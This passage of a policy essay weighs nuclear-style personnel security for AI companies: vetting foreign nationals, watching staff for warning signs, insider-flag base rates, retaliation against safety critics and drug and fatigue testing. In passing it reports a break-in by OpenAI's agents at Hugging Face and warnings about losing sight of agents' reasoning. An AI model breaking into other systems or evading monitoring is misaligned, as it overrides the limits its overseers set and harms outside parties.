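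The NRC's treatment of temporary suspensions is worth copying. An operator may withdraw a worker's access administratively while it investigates a concern or waits for an overdue check. The worker doesn't have to disclose this to later employers unless the withdrawal is still in force when they apply, or an operator then denied or ended their access unfavorably. Under a similar rule, a developer could suspend an engineer's access for a week over an unexplained file transfer, and the engineer wouldn't have to disclose the suspension later if the explanation proved innocent.

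### A government partnership or private vetting

The SL5 Standard, the draft for AI companies that want to withstand attacks by the most capable states, goes further than the NRC on foreign ties. It would have employees at every sensitivity level fill in what Thiergart and colleagues call a "Private SF-86." The SF-86 is the long questionnaire for US security clearances, and its topics include foreign contacts, travel and finances. The private version would use only sources that a company can lawfully access. For the two highest levels, the company would also interview the employee and their references. It would repeat the screening every 13 to 18 months, depending on the level.

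Giving the form to everyone seems excessive. The lowest level is for people with ordinary corporate access, so a recruiter or an accountant would have to disclose almost as much as a custodian of the weights. That creates a large store of sensitive files for little gain. Limiting the full questionnaire to people who could take the weights would better fit the rest of the draft, which increases other obligations as the level rises.

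The SL5 Task Force's online edition, updated on June 4, 2026 according to *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard*, sets out two routes. *Personnel Screening* explains that a developer could enter a formal partnership in which the government uses its existing powers to investigate people and decide their cases. The task force considers this the strongest form of assurance, but it needs the government's participation and may need new legal authority. A developer could instead use the five sensitivity levels on its own.

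Thiergart and colleagues describe private vetting as inherently limited, and the first open question on their list is whether it can suffice for SL5. The standard assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, years to spend and a budget of up to $1 billion. An operation of that size could give a recruit a plausible history and references to support it. A company's investigator would check that history against commercial databases and a few interviews.

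The government has two advantages that a company can't buy. First, it may already know that the researcher's friend is an intelligence officer, because it watches such people. The company would have only his name, and only if she listed him on the form. Second, a deliberate lie on the real SF-86 is a federal crime, while a lie on a company's copy might get the researcher fired, which she was already willing to risk.

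Nuclear plant operators investigate people and decide on access themselves, but the FBI supplies criminal records that the operators couldn't get on their own. The SL5 Task Force leaves room for a similar arrangement, observing that private vetting would benefit greatly from government information-sharing. But criminal records aren't enough for vetting people with access to model weights. A developer would need to know about a person's links to foreign intelligence, which agencies are much more reluctant to share.

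Such help now has some official basis. In June 2026, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to build partnerships with willing AI companies to secure the most advanced models. According to Just Security, the memorandum says this help may include "assisting with personnel vetting". It doesn't require companies to ask for help, and the phrase doesn't specify whether an agency would investigate people itself or only advise companies on how to do so.

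Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation about access. This would protect sources, but it conflicts with the nuclear rule on reviews because a company that receives only a "no" can't tell the researcher the grounds, and its managers can't review evidence they haven't seen. An independent reviewer with a clearance could examine the evidence on the researcher's behalf. Without such a review, a mistaken recommendation, such as one that confuses the researcher with someone who has a similar name, would be almost impossible to correct.

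The SL5 draft also departs from nuclear practice by allowing provisional access during vetting, as long as the company adds other controls. At a nuclear plant, a first-time applicant has to wait until vetting is complete. The nuclear approach looks better for weights, since a thief needs access only once. New staff could start with work that doesn't involve the weights, and most jobs should have enough of it to fill a few weeks.

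### What the rules ask of foreign nationals

None of the NRC's vetting steps requires a plant worker to be a US citizen. The operator must verify the immigration status that a foreign applicant claims. If an applicant has lived abroad and doesn't have seven years of US credit history, the operator must document its attempts to get financial information from the other country. This also applies to Americans who have lived abroad, so the requirement depends on where the records are rather than on citizenship. Section 73.57 also forbids operators from using FBI records in a way that discriminates by national origin.

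A background check on a recent arrival to the country may turn up little. The FBI may have few records on someone who came 18 months ago, so an empty record means less than it would for a lifelong resident. Former employers abroad may not reply. The regulation requires only a best effort to verify employment, and it accepts documented attempts to obtain a credit history. The reviewing official must still find that the information supports trusting the person, and can deny access if there is too little information.

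By contrast, the US government normally grants security clearances only to citizens, with narrow exceptions for foreigners whose expertise an agency needs. Citizenship doesn't guarantee a clearance, and RAND's guide to federal vetting lists foreign contacts, travel and dual citizenship among the concerns that come up in clearance cases.

Nuclear practice offers precedents for both admitting and excluding foreign nationals. Power plants can admit them after an individual check, but the Q clearance that the Department of Energy requires for its most sensitive material keeps nearly all of them out in practice. Because the theft of weights resembles the theft of that material, someone who wants to bar foreign nationals from weight access can reasonably cite the Q clearance. However, the weapons complex built its workforce under that restriction over decades, while AI companies built theirs without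 it.

The draft SL5 Standard (Thiergart and colleagues) lists the screening of non-US citizens, and of staff in international offices, as an open question. The answer affects the choice between the draft's two routes, because if a government partnership required ordinary clearances, the route with the strongest assurance would be closed to much of the staff.

### The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026

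For 18 days in June 2026, Anthropic had to operate under a rule that sorted people by nationality. Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* reports that the order came on June 12 in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and led the company to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and cut off its own foreign employees. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days before the order.

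The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the company shut out every user because the letter took effect immediately and there was no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

That problem mostly concerned customers. US employers must check each new employee's right to work, so they already hold documents on their employees' status. A developer could probably sort its own staff within days, though not in a single evening. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality.

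Anthropic said the letter gave no specifics, but that it understood the government's concern to be a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to ignore its restrictions. It had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known software flaws, and argued that other public models could find them too. Amazon and other companies had warned the department about jailbreaks, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The reported concern had little to do with employees, but foreign staff lost access because export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country.

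On June 26 the government partly lifted the controls, letting Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organizations, reportedly about 100, that run and defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and access returned the next day. In his second letter, Lutnick wrote that this was because Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks" in the models, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Engadget. That reason has nothing to do with how Anthropic vets its staff. Its foreign employees were no more or less trustworthy on July 1 than on June 12, so the episode shows how quickly a government can cut off their access to a model but offers no evidence that doing so made the model safer.

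Anthropic also objected to the process, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. A personnel rule written in advance that required individual decisions and gave people a right of review would meet much of that objection.

### Excluding foreign nationals or vetting them individually

A broader exclusion came up before the letter. According to Just Security, The Information reported that administration officials had floated barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models, and that industry pushback kept this out of an executive order in June. Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, has warned that AI companies employ foreign nationals with too little federal oversight. In a report by Mint, she argued that a spy can do damage without taking a model, just by learning what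 a company is working on and who its partners are.

There are some sensible arguments for excluding people by citizenship. A foreign government can threaten an employee's parents or refuse to renew a passport, and even an honest person may give in. US investigators can't easily check records in a country that doesn't cooperate. The developer can't get stolen weights back, so it may be reasonable to accept a lot of unfairness to avoid one theft. A citizenship rule is also quick to apply, whereas individual vetting takes time and skilled investigators, who are scarce.

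But the rule would miss many of the people it is supposed to stop. Foreign governments also recruit US citizens, including some with no family abroad. And US export rules don't count lawful permanent residents (green card holders) as "foreign persons." Alfozan is a Saudi citizen and a lawful permanent resident, according to Mint, so a rule excluding "foreign persons" wouldn't have applied to him. Anthropic's statement used the phrase "foreign national," which in ordinary use would include him. A drafter would have to choose between the two terms, and the broader one would remove far more staff.

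A citizenship rule could do serious harm to research. Just Security cites a finding by the think tank MacroPolo that 38 percent of researchers at leading AI conferences in 2024 took their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. Of the AI researchers educated in China, 72 percent now work at US institutions. These figures, like Georgetown's estimate for foreign-born or foreign-educated researchers, overstate how many people the rule would remove, because some have become US citizens and others are Americans who studied abroad. The number would still be large. China runs programs to recruit such people, and a researcher who leaves because of the rule takes their knowledge with them. That knowledge could be worth more to Chinese AI companies than a copy of a model that will be out of date in a year.

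The Just Security article proposes that companies look at each person's contacts and conduct instead. It borrows from the export rules for weapons technology, which in some circumstances let a company share technical data with foreign employees after screening them for "substantive contacts" with certain countries. These include regular travel there, continuing contact with the country's agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. For the most sensitive jobs, the article would add the guidelines the government uses to decide security clearances, which cover foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability. These checks address the invented researcher's secret much more directly than anything on the NRC's list.

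Individual vetting also has a weakness. Almost every Chinese researcher in the United States has continuing contact with Chinese nationals, starting with their parents. Rejecting people for that alone would exclude the same researchers as a ban while taking more time and paperwork, but disregarding it would miss the most obvious means of pressure. The official would have to ask something narrower, such as whether a relative works for the security services or whether the employee has reported an approach. The help in Memorandum 11 would be most useful for the question about relatives, because the company often can't find out the answer and intelligence agencies might know.

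Vetting also doesn't replace export licenses. If a job involves technology already subject to export controls, the company may need a license for each foreign employee and must keep that person away from the work while the application is pending. Under the weapons rules, the policy is to deny licenses for Chinese nationals. Just Security proposes keeping the affected employees out of work designed to draw weapons-related answers from a model, such as certain biological or nuclear tests, while letting them keep using the model for other things.

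A government can set different requirements for different jobs. The hypothetical developer has 40 people who administer storage and keys, and 300 researchers whose tools let them read the weights. Requiring clearances for the 40 would be disruptive but feasible, since their skills aren't unique to AI and the company could fill those jobs with citizens. Requiring them for the 300 would remove people the company can't easily replace, so individual vetting with government help seems better for that group. The developer would still rely on the honesty of some people about whom it can find out very little, but this is equally true of some of its American staff.

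## Watching for changes in behavior after access is granted

A background check can't find what a person has yet to do, as Linwei Ding's thefts from Google showed. An honest researcher can run into debt, fall out with her managers or meet a foreign intelligence officer long after a developer has cleared her. Nuclear power plants therefore require everyone with access to watch for changes in their colleagues, and they repeat some of the original checks. An AI developer could do the same, and it would also have logs of what people do with the weights. But most of the people flagged by either method will be honest, so a rule has to specify what happens after a flag.

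### What the nuclear rule requires

Section 73.56 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires people to pass an examination on recognizing behavior that could endanger the public or national security before they get unescorted access to a nuclear power plant. People who fail take remedial training and try again. About every 12 months, staff take a refresher course or pass the examination again. Operators can run the courses by video or on a computer, so an AI developer could run similar courses cheaply.

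AI companies already train staff about spies, but the warnings at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are about outsiders, according to Mint. Nuclear training focuses on coworkers instead.

Everyone in the program must report "any questionable behavior patterns or activities of others." Employees have to judge what counts, which could include a threat, an odd question about alarms or a habit of arguing with managers. They can report to a supervisor, who must promptly tell the reviewing official. The official decides what to re-examine and, if there is reason to doubt the person's trustworthiness or reliability, must suspend or end their access while the inquiry continues. Requiring supervisors to pass on reports even about useful people would matter at an AI company, where a launch may depend on a few researchers.

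Employees must also promptly report their own legal trouble, including any arrest, charge or conviction, but not minor matters such as speeding tickets. The reviewing official must reassess the person's access on the day the report arrives. Hiding an arrest is reason enough to end someone's access.

The operator repeats other checks on a schedule, which is tighter for critical roles such as network administrator:

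| Check | Most people with access | Critical roles |
|---|---|---|
| Review by the supervisor | Every year | Every year |
| Criminal record and credit history | Within five years | Within three years |
| Psychological reassessment | Not on a schedule | Within five years |

If a supervisor hasn't seen enough of an employee during the year to form a reasonable opinion, the supervisor must also interview them. If any required check is overdue, the operator suspends the person's access until it is done. Anyone who spends more than 30 days in a row outside the program loses access and must requalify. The same rule at an AI company could affect a researcher on parental leave or a long assignment elsewhere.

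The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *modernizing security requirements* (2026), a rule proposed in June, would loosen much of this. It would drop the repeat credit check and end the annual review for employees whose supervisors see them often enough to judge them anyway. Plants could also repeat the criminal check less often if they joined a government monitoring program, such as an FBI service that automatically reports new arrests. Cost is part of the reason, since the agency is acting under a presidential order to reduce the burden of its security rules. The agency also argues that criminal checks and behavioral observation find problems more effectively than repeat credit checks, but it cites operating experience without giving figures.

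Automatic notices would suit AI companies better than a check every five years. Many employees will leave before a five-year check, and Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging an OpenAI conference room, had worked there for only about 15 months. But arrests are probably rare among well-paid engineers, and the nuclear duty to self-report covers only legal trouble. A rule for weights should therefore also require staff to report approaches by foreign officials, or by strangers who take an unusual interest in their work.

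### What colleagues notice and what logs record

Software can do some of the monitoring. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2025), a report from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, examines its use at nuclear sites. A typical system builds a baseline of normal behavior from door records, network activity and similar data, then flags departures such as an unusual login or data transfer.

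For model weights, useful records would include who read a file, from which machine, how much data left and where it went. A log might show that an engineer who normally loads one model for testing read four others last night, which colleagues probably wouldn't see. Software can also compare records that people rarely look at together. Ding had an intern use his badge at Google while Ding was in China. If Ding logged in to Google's network from there, a system that compared badge records with login locations could have detected the conflict.

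The badge record wrongly showed Ding in the office, but the intern knew he wasn't there. A colleague may also notice that an engineer has become bitter about a lost promotion, keeps asking about someone else's project or has just photographed a screen. Baweja and colleagues point out that monitoring systems detect only observable behavior, and that people can add judgment and knowledge of the individual.

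A careful insider could get past both. At the hypothetical developer, 300 researchers use tools that let them read the weights in their ordinary work, so a theft that looks like an experiment may not raise suspicion. An insider could also increase transfers gradually until large ones fell within his baseline. Baselines are less reliable in research because people keep trying things they haven't done before. If employees use AI agents to run experiments overnight, the developer also needs to record who started each agent, or the baseline will reflect the agents' behavior instead of the employee's.

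In the OpenAI case, the alleged warning signs were spread across several places. Prosecutors say that Alfozan used a productivity tool to look up meeting rooms, calendars and the whereabouts of the company's leaders, according to CNN's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding a ‘sophisticated recording device’* (2026). Cameras recorded him near the conference room nearly a dozen times in September, but the room had no camera when someone installed the listening device, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. Plenty of employees look up calendars and walk past meeting rooms, so neither fact alone seems enough to have justified an investigation.

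A regular sweep of the room turned up the recorder, which OpenAI believes had been there for about two days. The company says it then used its own AI models to work out where the device came from and who had planted it. That is much easier than prediction, because OpenAI already knew that somebody had planted a recorder.

### Whether warning signs predict anything

It is hard to measure how often coworkers report the warning signs they notice, since nobody records the reports that people decide not to make. Employees have reasons to keep quiet. The colleague may be a friend, the sign may mean nothing, and a report could end someone's career in a field with few employers.

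Past cases can also make warning signs look more useful than they are. After an arrest, colleagues remember that the person had money troubles or worked strange hours. To know whether those signs predict anything, a researcher would have to count how many honest employees show them too. If half the staff work strange hours, knowing that someone does so does very little to help identify a thief.

Software has a similar problem. Few insider cases are known, so developers have little data for training or testing their systems, and according to Baweja and colleagues they fall back on substitute measures that may not work in practice. The report concludes that nobody should use AI to predict who will become an insider threat, and that AI should only supply information to the professionals who make the decision. It expresses particular doubt about software that gives each person an overall trustworthiness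 score, and suggests that poor performance may be an insurmountable obstacle to such software.

Baweja and colleagues cite earlier work which found that insiders carried out or helped with virtually all the nuclear thefts whose circumstances are known. Observation that catches some such insiders may therefore still be worthwhile, even if it can't identify them in advance.

### Ten malicious insiders among 10,000 people

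Suppose 10,000 people have access and 10 of them are malicious. A monitoring program would flag 60 percent of the malicious people and 2 percent of everyone else. These numbers are invented, and the program is probably better than most real ones.

The program flags 6 of the 10 malicious insiders and misses the other 4. It also flags 2 percent of the 9,990 honest people, which is about 200. Of the 206 people flagged, 6 are malicious:

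6 / (6 + 200) ≈ 0.03, or about 3 percent.

A flagged person is therefore almost certainly honest. This happens because there are 999 honest people for every malicious one, so even a small error rate among the honest produces far more flags than the program's successes do. Changing the program's accuracy changes the result as follows:

| Malicious people flagged | Honest people flagged | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are true |
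|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 6 | 200 | 3% |
| 100% | 2% | 10 | 200 | 5% |
| 99% | 1% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 60% | 0.2% | 6 | 20 | 23% |

Cutting false alarms to a tenth greatly increases the share of flags that are correct, while catching every malicious insider barely changes it. The third row shows why a vendor's claim of 99 percent accuracy shouldn't be reassuring. Baweja and colleagues mention a machine-learning system that reached 99 percent in spotting suspicious anomalies on a simulated research reactor, and they warn that even rates this high can fail when the target is very rare.

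Observation also continues for years. If the program wrongly flags 2 percent of honest people each year, and each year's errors are independent, nearly 10 percent of honest employees, or more than 950 people, will get at least one flag within five years. In practice the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as those who work unusual hours, so fewer people would be flagged but the burden on them would be greater.

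A single AI developer would have fewer flags to deal with. At the same rates, the hypothetical developer would flag about 7 of the 340 people who could take its weights, few enough to investigate each case properly. But at one malicious insider per thousand people, most groups of 340 would contain none, and every flag in those groups would be false.

### What should follow a flag

A flag raises the chance that someone is malicious from 0.1 percent to about 3 percent, which justifies a closer look but is far too low to fire anyone over.

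A second check can help a lot if it uses different evidence. Suppose an investigator checks all 206 people, correctly identifies 80 percent of the malicious ones and wrongly suspects 5 percent of the honest ones. That leaves about 5 malicious people and 10 honest ones, so roughly a third of those still under suspicion are malicious. But if the investigator only reads the same log that caused the flag, the second check will repeat many of the first one's mistakes. Asking the engineer's project lead whether the experiment needed those files would be better.

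The developer also has to decide what the person may do in the meantime. The nuclear rule requires suspension once the reviewing official has reason to doubt someone, and a 3 percent chance hardly meets that standard. A rule for weights could instead let the developer stop the person from moving weights for a few days without restricting their other work, since a short interruption does far less harm than a theft that nobody can undo.

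Baweja and colleagues want a human to investigate every alert before anyone acts on it. That is right for decisions about people, but a system that detects a large unexplained transfer of weights should stop the transfer immediately and let a human decide whether to resume it. Otherwise someone could finish copying the weights before anyone reads the alert.

Some of the report's other recommendations would also work well for AI developers. The system should show exactly which behavior caused an alert, and keep that separate from what the software inferred. More than one person should review each alert, because software may treat cultural differences or neurodivergent behavior as suspicious. A developer should also delete flags it has investigated and dismissed, or at least keep them from counting against the person later. The nuclear official reassesses people on their "accumulated information,"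 and under that standard an honest employee with three dismissed flags could easily start to look guilty.

### Using the program against critics

A company could use reports about colleagues to get rid of someone who complains. An engineer who thinks a model is unsafe might argue with managers, collect documents and talk privately to outsiders, much as an engineer preparing to steal the model might. A manager could report the critic in bad faith as unstable. The reviewing official, who decides what a reassessment includes, could then order a psychological evaluation and suspend the critic's access until it was over. Baweja and colleagues list harassment and retribution among the possible misuses of monitoring software.

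A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell security enforcement from retaliation. On October 1, 2026, the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It had suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher, according to a Wall Street Journal account in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on the app Signal. The inquiry began after a September article about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

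OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired violated clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described, and that the company has never fired anyone for raising concerns.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, during METR's investigation of a July break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face. He says OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings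 that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. In a letter described in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024 with Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom it fired and accused of a leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He had also warned OpenAI's leaders that they were doing too little to stop foreign attackers. According to Portfolio's *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára* (2024), he attributes his firing to that warning, and OpenAI denies that it was the reason.

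The public evidence doesn't settle either case. A leaker would likely use disappearing messages, but so would a researcher who is afraid of their employer. A company can be glad to see a critic leave and also have a real secret to protect. OpenAI's wish to protect its designs isn't a pretext in itself, since Anthropic also withholds model architectures from the METR staff to whom it gives otherwise broad access.

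### What legal protection would add

The nuclear access rule would at least have left a record. A plant worker who loses access for cause can ask in writing for all the information behind the decision, and the operator must promptly provide it, though it may remove sources' names. Korbak says he got nothing in writing. But this right covers access, not employment, so it wouldn't by itself stop a company from firing someone.

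A separate NRC rule, section 50.7, bars plant operators and their contractors from firing or otherwise punishing workers for raising safety concerns with their employer or the NRC. A worker can complain to the Department of Labor, which can order reinstatement and back pay, and the NRC can fine the operator. The rule doesn't protect a worker from discipline for legitimate reasons, so cases often depend on the employer's motive.

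No equivalent federal law specifically protects AI workers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act went to a House committee in May 2025, but by late November 2026 the committee had not met to amend and vote on it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects frontier developers' staff whose job is to deal with the most serious safety risks when they report serious dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority or people inside the company who can act on the report. It doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR among the recipients of protected reports.

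A government that requires AI companies to observe their staff should therefore include protection against retaliation in the same rule. The reviewing official shouldn't answer to research or product managers. If a flagged employee had recently raised a safety concern, an outside body should review the case before the company permanently ends their access, and the company should have to show that it would have treated any other employee the same way. The company should log every search of its monitoring data so that an independent reviewer can check whether a manager was looking for something to use against one person.

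The rule should also name the outside evaluators staff may contact and state what information staff may share with them. Contact with a listed evaluator wouldn't be suspicious by itself. If OpenAI had such a list for METR, the argument with Korbak would at least be about whether a particular message broke a particular rule.

These safeguards wouldn't resolve a case in which a critic had broken the rules. An outside body could establish the violation, but it would struggle to determine whether the company would have overlooked the same thing in a more agreeable employee. A review could also come too late. If a company suspends a safety researcher the week it decides whether to release a model, and a reviewer clears her a month later, the company will already have made the decision without her.

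A legal right to complain cannot stop people from being afraid, either. The three researchers wrote that abrupt firings like theirs were "chilling the open culture" at OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. They also say that nearly 400 employees signed a petition in July for an industry-wide slowdown. Some of those employees might not have signed if they had thought a colleague could report them for it. This fear would hurt security too, because people who think the company uses reports to punish dissent will be reluctant to report a colleague who really worries them.

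## Testing fitness for duty: drugs, alcohol and fatigue

Colleagues may not notice that someone is drunk or exhausted, or may not report it. US nuclear plants therefore test staff for drugs and alcohol, and limit the hours of those whose mistakes could be most serious. An AI developer could do both, but the case for limiting hours is stronger, because a tired administrator can expose a model's weights by mistake, while a drug test mostly detects drug use on an earlier day.

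### Who gets tested, and when

eCFR's *Fitness for Duty Programs* gives the full text of Part 26, the NRC's regulations on fitness for duty. The testing program covers everyone with unescorted access to a power plant's protected area, from reactor operators to clerks, as well as the people who administer the tests. At existing plants, coverage depends mainly on physical access, so a rule for model weights would also have to cover people who reach them over a network.

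According to eCFR's *Drug and alcohol testing*, operators must test people on five occasions:

- before they get access
- at random and without warning
- for cause, when their behavior or credible information, such as a colleague's report, suggests substance abuse
- after an event, if their error may have contributed to a serious injury, an excessive release of radiation or a substantial loss of plant safety
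- as follow-up, to check that someone with a past problem is still abstaining

The number of random tests each year must equal at least half the number of people in the program. At that minimum, fewer than half of them get tested, because someone who gives a sample today can be picked again tomorrow. With 1,000 people and 500 tests, each person's chance of avoiding every test is about (1 − 1/1,000)^500, or 61 percent, so about 39 percent of staff get a random test in a given year.

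The standard panel covers marijuana, cocaine, opioids, amphetamines, phencyclidine (PCP) and alcohol. It omits LSD and ketamine, though an operator may add other controlled drugs.

A laboratory reports a drug only above a cutoff. For cocaine, the cutoff is 150 nanograms of metabolites (the traces left as the body breaks a drug down) per milliliter of urine on the first test and 100 on a more precise second test. For marijuana, the cutoffs are 50 and 15. A blood alcohol level of 0.04 percent is a violation at any time. The threshold falls to 0.03 percent after an hour at work and 0.02 percent after two, because someone with a low reading later in the shift probably started it with a higher one.

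A medical review officer, who must be a licensed physician, reviews a positive laboratory result before it counts as a violation. If a researcher tested positive because she takes a prescribed amphetamine for attention deficit disorder, the officer would speak to her, confirm the prescription and clear her. If she had borrowed a friend's tablets, the officer would report the misuse, but it would count as a positive test only if there were also clinical signs of abuse. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's June 2026 proposal would drop the requirement for clinical signs when people admit to using someone else's medication.

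The penalties rise steeply:

| Violation | Minimum loss of access |
|---|---|
| First positive test | 14 days |
| Second positive test | 5 years |
| Using or selling drugs, or drinking, in the protected area | 5 years |
| Any further violation after a five-year denial | Permanent |
| Cheating on a test or refusing to take one | Permanent, even the first time |

Someone who tests positive once must also satisfy a substance abuse expert before returning, and then take follow-up tests. The NRC treats deception as far worse than drug use. It would make sense for rules on access to model weights to do the same, because someone who smuggles in synthetic urine has shown they are willing to defeat a security control.

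### Limits on working hours

Part 26 limits the hours of reactor operators, armed guards, some maintenance workers and a few others. They may work no more than:

- 16 hours in any 24
- 26 hours in any 48
- 72 hours in any seven days

These workers must have at least 10 hours off between shifts, or 8 when a crew changes its schedule, and a break of at least 34 hours in any nine-day period. Over longer periods, the operator must either give them a minimum number of days off or limit them to an average of 54 hours a week over up to six weeks.

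These limits still allow long hours. A storage administrator at an AI company could work from 8 a.m. to 10 p.m. on Monday and start at 8 a.m. again on Tuesday, but would have to stop at 8 p.m. that day because of the limit of 26 hours in two days. Six 12-hour days would meet the weekly limit of 72 hours exactly, but the 54-hour average would prevent the administrator from working that much every week.

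An operator may waive the work-hour limits only to deal with or prevent a threat to safety or security, and a supervisor must first assess the worker. Workers can also declare themselves too tired to work. If someone else notices that a worker isn't alert, a trained supervisor other than the person who noticed must assess the worker. The operator can't rule out fatigue just because the worker's hours were within the limits.

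The operator needn't count unscheduled work from home, such as advice by phone, toward work hours if it totals no more than about 30 minutes in a single break. Copying this exception into an AI rule would be dangerous, because an administrator woken at 3 a.m. can approve a transfer of weights in 30 seconds. A rule for weights should count every approval as work, however short, and make non-urgent requests wait until morning.

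The limits on working hours don't apply to companies that hold bomb-usable quantities of nuclear material, although those companies must still test for drugs and alcohol. The NRC wrote the limits for reactors, where a tired operator can contribute to an accident. Anyone who proposes similar limits for people with access to model weights would be using a safety measure to prevent theft, and should explain how fatigue makes theft easier.

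### What the tests find

The NRC staff presentation *Fitness for Duty Program Performance and Trends and Regulatory Updates* (2022) gives draft results for 2021. NRC's *Summary of FFD Program Performance Reports for 2000* includes older figures on for-cause testing.

| Type of test | Year | Tests | Positive | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before access | 2021 | 63,044 | 733 | 1.16% |
| Random | 2021 | 45,528 | 274 | 0.60% |
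| For cause | 2000 | 883 | 138 | 15.6% |

Plant operators reported that 1,174 workers failed tests in 2025, the most in five years, according to NRC slides cited in *Nuclear Plants Reported More Than 1,100 Drug or Alcohol Testing Violations* (Moltzen, 2026). A record 293 workers were caught trying to cheat. The NRC estimates that cheating accounts for 25 to 30 percent of drug violations in a typical year, and most cheaters hand over a sample that isn't their own. The agency has proposed letting plants use saliva for every kind of test, because watching someone give saliva invades their privacy less.

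For-cause tests are positive for drugs far more often than random tests, as one would expect when a supervisor has already seen something odd. The same is true outside nuclear power. Among US workers whose jobs require testing under federal rules, 12.6 percent of for-cause urine tests and 1.9 percent of random ones were positive in 2024, according to Quest Diagnostics' *DTI 2025 Tables* (2025).

Random tests still catch people whom nobody suspects, but the results can arrive too late to keep them from working. On July 17, 2025, a licensed reactor operator at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee gave a random sample during a training week, and two days later he performed reactor duties. The laboratory didn't report until July 28, when it found 248 nanograms of cocaine metabolites per milliliter. He tested positive again two months later when he tried to regain access. A custodian of model weights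 in the same position would have had 11 days between the sample and the result to copy them.

The NRC now proposes to halve the random testing rate to 25 percent for most employees of plant operators, citing about 35 years of low positive rates. Contractors, reactor operators, guards and some supervisors would stay at 50 percent. New York State objects that the agency hasn't properly analyzed the effect. The low positive rates can't settle this, because they might mean that few employees use drugs or that the tests deter them. Comparing similar plants with different testing rates would be more informative. Aviation already uses rates of 25 percent for drugs and 10 percent for alcohol, according to NBAA's *DOT Drug and Alcohol Testing Rates Remain at Minimum Levels* (2025).

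Random testing would find very little at the hypothetical AI developer. Its 40 administrators would take 20 tests a year at the 50 percent rate. If they tested positive as often as nuclear workers did in 2021, the company would find one drug user about every eight years. Testing all 340 people who could take the weights would find about one a year, who would almost certainly not be a thief. AI staff may well use drugs more often than nuclear workers, but the extra positive tests would not mean there were more thieves. Staff in a small group might also work out when tests were likely. The NRC addresses this at small plants by having an outside administrator combine their workers into one pool, which several AI companies could copy.

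### Mistakes, blackmail and reliability

The best reason to test fitness at a reactor is that an impaired operator may make a mistake. Mistakes with model weights seldom hurt anyone immediately, and an administrator can often reverse them, but not always in time. At the end of a 15-hour day, an administrator might give the wrong group permission to read a model. Correcting the permission the next morning does not help if somebody copied the file overnight. A tired administrator might also switch off an alarm that keeps interrupting other work, or approve a request without checking who sent it.

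Attackers already take advantage of worn-down approvers. Uber reported in 2022 that an intruder with a contractor's stolen password kept trying to log in, which sent the contractor repeated approval requests until the contractor accepted one. Limiting working hours might not have prevented this, but the case shows that persistence can get someone past a control. For model weights, fatigue is dangerous mainly because it makes an outsider's deception more likely to work.

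Drugs and alcohol can cause the same mistakes, but a urine test is a poor way to prevent them because it detects metabolites that may remain after the effects have gone. A breath test for alcohol comes much closer to measuring present impairment. Neither test would detect that an administrator had slept only three hours because of a sick child, and such fatigue is probably a more common risk at an AI company than drugs or alcohol.

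Another argument for testing is that drug use can expose employees to blackmail. A foreign intelligence officer could threaten to reveal an employee's drug use unless the employee copied a file. Testing would remove some employees who are vulnerable to this threat and might discourage others from using drugs. But it would do nothing about blackmail over gambling debts or an affair, and it could make the threat over drug use worse. Legal cannabis use at weekends gives a blackmailer no leverage if the company doesn't care about it, but it would if a positive test could end the employee's career. Part 26 reduces this problem by setting a fairly short suspension for a first positive test and requiring operators to offer confidential help. An AI rule with harsher penalties for a first offense would give the intelligence officer more leverage.

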